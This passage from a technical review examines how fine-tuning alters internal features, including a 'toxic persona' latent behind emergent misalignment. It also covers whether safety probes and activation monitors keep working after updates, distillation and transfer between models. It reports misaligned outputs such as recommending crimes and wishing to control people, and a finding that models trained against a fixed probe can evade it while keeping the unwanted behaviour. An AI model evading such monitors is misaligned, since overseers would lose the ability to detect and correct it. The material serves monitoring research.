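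The crosscoder's dictionary may also miss important differences. Over whole responses, its reconstruction of the difference between the two Gemma models closed about 60% of the gap in predictions, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%. Dumas and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations, which closed 88% of the gap. This method captures more of what changed, but it doesn't settle whether a feature is new, because the difference also points along a feature's direction when an old feature becomes active on a new input.

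### Persona features

The clearest cases of reuse come from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models sometimes produced text recommending crimes or expressing a wish to control people.

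Researchers at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose on 44 test questions. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding each decoder vector to the model's activations. A latent they call "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on misalignment. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

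There is good evidence that the toxic persona direction existed before the fine-tuning. The dictionary was not trained on activations from the misaligned models, and the latent responds to a recognisable kind of ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o also produced misaligned answers, so the later layers already used the direction in a way that led to such answers. Some reused features only have their effect after fine-tuning. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in a base Llama model that makes a fine-tuned version reconsider its reasoning but does not have this effect in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how later layers use the direction.

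Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, which lowers the loss. But the character is also associated with other bad behaviour, which becomes more likely too.

The toxic persona latent can become more active before behaviour visibly changes. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, the latent was already substantially more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the data was incorrect for health advice, and 75% for code.

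In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, so that changes due to the subject alone would largely cancel out. In all four, the bad advice strengthened latents for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It weakened latents for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

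Only 7% to 27% of latents changed their average activity. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of latents. Such figures depend on the test inputs. Vetter and colleagues used the same 44 questions as the GPT-4o study, and a latent that is inactive on all of them in every model shows no change, even if fine-tuning has changed its activity on other text.

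A latent can also shift a lot without affecting the behaviour. Most of the latents that shifted furthest had no obvious connection to misalignment. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading the latents' descriptions, and 20% of these caused misalignment when strengthened. The size of a latent's shift did not predict the strength of this effect. Researchers can therefore use activation drift to decide which labels to recheck, but they need interventions to find out which changes affect behaviour.

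The evidence for reuse is strongest when fine-tuning is short and narrow, as it was in both studies. Wang and colleagues expected the model's representations to remain similar for this reason, and warn that longer fine-tuning may require other tools, such as crosscoders. Dumas and colleagues looked for base latents that were more active in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but could not interpret the results. The possible reasons they give include the chat markers, a poor dictionary and too large a difference between the models. Full chat training may therefore involve both reuse and new features, and current methods can't measure the proportion of each.

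### What happens to a label

A label such as "quotations from morally questionable characters" combines a direction with a claim about which inputs activate it. Fine-tuning can make that claim false even if the direction remains valid. After a model is trained on bad advice, its toxic persona latent also activates on ordinary user questions. A researcher relying on the old label might dismiss this activity as a dictionary error and miss that the model has changed.

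Suppose a latent is active on 100 passages in a test collection, and 90 of them fit its label. After fine-tuning, it is active on the same 100 passages and also on 300 pieces of everyday advice, so the label now fits fewer than a quarter of the cases. A researcher would have to run the new model on a broad range of text, including the kind of input it was fine-tuned for, and rewrite the label based on what activates the latent there. Comparing decoder vectors or retesting the latent on the original 100 passages would not reveal the problem.

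## Whether probes survive a change of weights

Running an old probe on a new model's activations is the most direct test of whether an interpretation has survived. It doesn't require refitting a dictionary, whose random seed could affect the result, or deciding when two latents count as the same.

### Reuse, recalibration and retraining

Reusing a probe means running it unchanged on the new model. Recalibrating it means keeping its direction but choosing a new threshold. Retraining it means fitting a new direction to labelled activations from the new model.

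If the old probe works unchanged after the weights change, its direction and threshold both still apply. If it works only after recalibration, the direction still ranks inputs correctly, but the scores have shifted. If only a retrained probe works, the activations still contain the information, but the old direction no longer represents the property.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe while reinforcement learning trained a model on a coding reward. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The paper cautions against attributing the smaller drop to erased information and the rest of the larger drop to rotation. A retrained linear probe also does worse if the information survives in a form that no single direction captures. The original probe can also do worse because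 activity along its direction has become noisier, even if nothing has rotated.

Most studies measure probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it tests the probe's direction but not the threshold, which a monitor also needs.

### How a probe can survive rotation

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves, each with a spread of 1, whose centres are a distance d′ apart. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean d′ and spread √2, so

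AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose the direction that separates the two classes turns by an angle θ during further training. If the noise is equal in all directions and the classes stay equally far apart, the separation along the old probe is only d′ cos θ. With d′ = 3 and cos θ = 0.6 (a turn of 53 degrees), the separation falls by 40%, to 1.8, but AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.90.

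A monitor with a fixed threshold can degrade much more. The threshold in the table is set at 2.33, which originally gives false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The rotation does not move the centre of the harmless scores.

| Change in the model | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| Direction turns by 53 degrees | 0.90 | 30% | 1% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.98 | 95% | 9% |

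Recalibration fully repairs the last case, because raising the threshold by 1 restores the original rates. After the rotation, a lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts but would also cause more false alarms.

How much a probe loses depends on the change in the size of the separation as well as on the angle. Suppose training keeps the old separation of 3 and adds a separation of 1.73 at right angles to it. The total separation is now 3.46, and its direction has turned by 30 degrees. The separation along the old probe is still 3, so the probe works as well as before, although a retrained probe could do better. The cosine of the angle gives the share of the new model's separation that the old probe keeps, and that separation may be larger than the old one.

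### From base models to distilled and chat models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes from four base models, unchanged, on two successors of each model. Three of the base models were from the Qwen2.5 family and one was from Llama 3.1, and they had 7 to 32 billion parameters. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1. In this form of distillation, the student starts from the base model's weights, so the old probe can be applied to the student's layers without conversion.

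Tsatsos trained the probes to detect unsafe requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. A second test used prompts from another collection, OR-Bench. The safety direction in the table runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

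| Successor | Rotation of the safety direction | Change in AUROC on XSTest | Change in AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 30.5° to 35.1° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Chat | 17.1° to 33.6° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The probes ranked prompts about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation did not predict how much their performance changed. One reason is that the successors separated the two classes slightly better than their base models did. In all eight cases, probes retrained on the successors scored higher than the original probes had on the base models.

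In the distilled models, the old probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a retrained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% the cosine rule predicts. A probe's direction usually differs from the safety direction, and movement at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't affect its score. Some of the rotation was probably of this kind, though Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it is based on four models.

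Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

The surviving probes may partly be detecting alarming language. On XSTest the base models' probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, well above the 0.73 of a classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench they scored 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier scored 0.64. A probe that relies on wording is more likely to keep working after an update, because the new model receives the same words. The stable AUROC is therefore weaker evidence that the models kept a representation of harm itself.

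The threshold held up less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. AUROC on this collection changed by at most 0.042, so someone who checked only AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms.

### Fine-tuning that breaks probes

Duan found that probes often perform worse after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The study tested probes for four properties at six depths in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. After quantization, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of the probe tests. It fell that much in 43% of tests after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and in 54% after QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

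The results depended heavily on the property. The figures in the table cover all the updates, including quantization.

| Property | Tests with a drop of at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in cases caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
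| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

For high-stakes situations, AUROC typically dropped by only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a low false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. The bell-curve calculation predicts this pattern.

Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. Even if all 16 were in probes for personal information, fine-tuning still caused a large drop in at least 82% of the tests of those probes. Duan suggests that these probes are fragile because personal information is a narrow property, and because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the model handles it.

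Duan and Tsatsos disagree less than their headline results suggest. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, which Tsatsos also trained probes on. Both found that probes for unsafe requests in XSTest usually survive, but Duan's results show that probes for other properties may not.

In most of the failures Duan examined, the new model's activations still contained the information the probe was trained to detect. In a check of 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scored the mapped activations.

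Fitting a map between the two models' activations met the standard for a repair in all 111 cases that needed one. The standard was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost performance, but recovery was often nearly complete. For personal information, the repaired probes scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

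When a model is trained against a probe, its behaviour needs to be checked separately. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model can learn to evade a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour, even though a new probe can still detect the property.

### Probes across pretraining checkpoints

Some probes also keep working through long stretches of pretraining. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a checkpoint would solve a given problem. Developers could use them to estimate a checkpoint's performance in about three minutes instead of spending most of an hour generating and marking answers.

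They compared two probe designs. The submodel probe is a small transformer that takes in the checkpoint's activations from every layer, and the LoRA probe adds small trained adjustments to the checkpoint's weights. The table shows the results of training a probe on an early checkpoint and applying it unchanged to the last one. Apertus is another family of open models.

| Probe and model | Trained at step | AUROC at that step | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
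|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel, OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| LoRA, OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| Submodel, Apertus 8B | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |

The LoRA probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Liu and colleagues explain that the probe's adjustments fit one set of weights and become obsolete as pretraining changes them. A new LoRA probe trained at step 1,400,000 again scored 0.674, so the information was still available.

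These results don't show that concepts keep their directions. The probes are not single directions, and a linear probe scored only 0.58 on the checkpoint where the researchers compared designs. All the checkpoints also come well after the early phase when feature directions turn most.

A probe could also transfer by recognising difficult problems, since many problems are difficult at every checkpoint. One of the paper's tests suggests that this happens. When the researchers added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, its success rate fell from 50% to 29%. The probe still ranked the problems well, with its AUROC staying at about 0.76. But its average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%, so it missed most of the decline in the model's ability. Liu and colleagues call the link between activations and success an "invariant property" of the architecture, which is a stronger claim than these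 tests support.

### When the read-out changes

If a probe still works after the weights change, the property is still readable, but the model may use it differently. *Represented but misread* examines this in judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated human from AI texts well both before and after post-training, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

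Post-training made these answers worse on average, lowering their d′ by 0.34. For a model that starts at chance, that would lower the AUROC of its answers from 0.50 to about 0.40. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain a result below chance, because it would affect all texts alike and leave their ranking unchanged.

To find where the change arose, the study exchanged internal states between checkpoints of two models. From the middle layers onwards, exchanging the states at the question and the answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the change in the answers, but exchanging the states at the text itself did not. Post-training had therefore left the representation of the text largely intact and changed how later positions used it. In the earlier layers of one model, however, the text states also contributed to the change.

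In one training experiment, adding only 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages. The probes at the text positions changed little.

Post-training can also improve the read-out. Probes detected almost perfectly in every model whether statements containing negations were true, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training largely fixed that. A constant probe score would not have revealed this improvement or the decline for authorship.

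Where a probe reads the activations may therefore affect whether it survives. Duan's probes read the last position of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. If post-training mainly changes what happens after the user's text, it would affect probes at the end of a chat prompt more. This conjecture could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

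### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

A separately trained model has its own axes and often a different width. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied ordinary probes from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral 7B and the reverse. The probes performed at chance, even though both models have the same width and depth.

Relative representations avoid the problem by describing each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. With 300 anchors, each activation becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's width. Rotating all the activations together leaves the angles unchanged, so a probe trained on the angles would still work even after the 90-degree rotation that makes an ordinary probe fail. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, so they don't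 have to decide which layers correspond. A new model only has to process the anchors, and needs no labels.

For each target model, they chose the source probe that had worked best on the other source models. On average, the transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of the same-model probes' advantage over guessing, depending on the type of task, but some failed completely.

| Task | Target model's own probe | Transferred probe |
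|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two choices) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Will the solution be correct, MATH | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The same MATH task, GPT-OSS-20B only | 0.785 | 0.524 |

The loss on TruthfulQA came mainly from Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model on that task. Its own probe worked well, but probes from every other model performed near chance on it. On MATH, the same happened with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Probes for trivia questions transferred to it without difficulty, so it isn't incompatible with other models' probes in general. It was the only model in the MATH test that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, but the researchers couldn't establish whether this caused the failure.

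### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

Researchers can also fit a map between two models' activations on the same unlabelled sentences and use it to transfer a probe from one model to the other. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested such maps across 30 pairings of six models and found that the map with the closest fit did not transfer probes best.

The most successful map was orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the best rotation and doesn't stretch or shrink directions. More flexible maps, including ridge regression and neural networks, reproduced the activations more closely, but their typical AUROC over four tasks was 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes. Increasing the number of sentences from 600 to 20,000 did not change the ranking.

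The cause is that flexible maps save effort on directions that vary little in the sentences used to fit them. Suppose topic has a variance of 9 in ordinary text and a safety-related property has a variance of 0.25. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 keeps

9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the topic direction, and

0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20% of the safety direction.

The two directions have a total variance of 9.25, so even losing the safety direction completely would remove less than 3% of it. But a probe that gave both directions equal weight would now give topic 4.5 times as much weight as safety. In the real models, ridge regression shrank the quarter of directions with the least variance about seven times as strongly as the quarter with the most.

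The probes that transferred best used the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other. More elaborate probes can fit fine details of one model that others don't share. For one such probe on TruthfulQA, more labelled training data raised the AUROC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on other models from 0.72 to 0.62.

A transferred probe could score well even when its direction differed greatly from that of the target model's own probe. On a set of mathematics problems, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.13. Under the equal-noise rule, the transferred probe should have scored about 0.54, barely better than guessing, but it scored 0.78, close to the score of the target's own probe. Several quite different directions can separate the same classes when noise and information are spread unevenly.

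Alpman and Altun also compared Procrustes with the relative representations of Bakker and Louizos, and Procrustes scored 0.11 to 0.19 higher. The size of the gap may depend on the anchors, which Bakker and Louizos drew from each task's training data.

Ridge regression can work well if the fitting data cover what the probe detects. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used it to fit maps that transfer a sentiment probe between models, testing 110 pairings of 11 models. The probe classified 81.7% of reviews correctly when they fitted the map on ordinary questions. Adding unlabelled reviews to the fitting data raised this to 89.6%, the same as the target models' own probes. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 57.5%, not far above chance.

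The data used to fit the map must match the probe's inputs, and a shared subject isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues also carried over a direction used to pick the correct answer to a science question. Their general data already included 600 questions from that test, but the map recovered only 16% of the direction's benefit, because the direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. With unlabelled question-answer pairs, the map recovered 88%. The two studies are therefore compatible. A close fit on ordinary text is poor evidence that a probe will transfer, because the fit may leave out the part of the activation space that the probe uses.

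A different design gives each model its own adapter into one shared space. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), probes trained in that space on four models scored 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on a newly added OLMo model. The new model needed its own adapter, but the probes and their thresholds did not change.

Maps can't help when the property a probe predicts differs between models. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. After transfer, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. The models often changed their answers on different prompts, so even a perfectly transferred probe would have predicted the wrong model's behaviour. Transferred probes also had difficulty with attacks hidden in documents of about 4,000 tokens. This was mainly due to the change of input, since probes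 trained on short prompts had difficulty even when used on the same model.

### Choosing a new threshold

Recalibration can fail even if the probe's direction is good. Alpman and Altun set a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of one collection of harmless prompts, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest. The transferred probe gave false alarms on 31% of these, compared with 27% for a probe trained on the target model, so most of the increase came from the different prompts rather than the change of model.

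With the threshold set instead on half of XSTest's safe prompts, the false-alarm rate on the other half was close to 5%. At that rate, the transferred probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the target model's own probe. Setting this threshold required harmless prompts similar to those in the test, but no harmful ones.

A threshold based on harmful examples has the same weakness. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but even on the base models, those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer who updates a model and then tests the old threshold on new prompts can't tell which change caused a failure unless they also run the old model on those prompts.

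### Monitors in production

Google DeepMind uses probes as monitors in Gemini, and Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also says the team considers such monitoring urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Developers who fit a monitoring tool to one version's activations face the same choice between reusing, recalibrating and retraining it when the next version arrives.

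Rechecking every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tested whether developers could predict which ones would fail. The predictor used only information available before the update, such as the type of update, the probe's depth and how well the probe had separated the classes. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing. Duan recommends it only for deciding what to recheck first, because a low predicted risk doesn't show that a particular probe still works.
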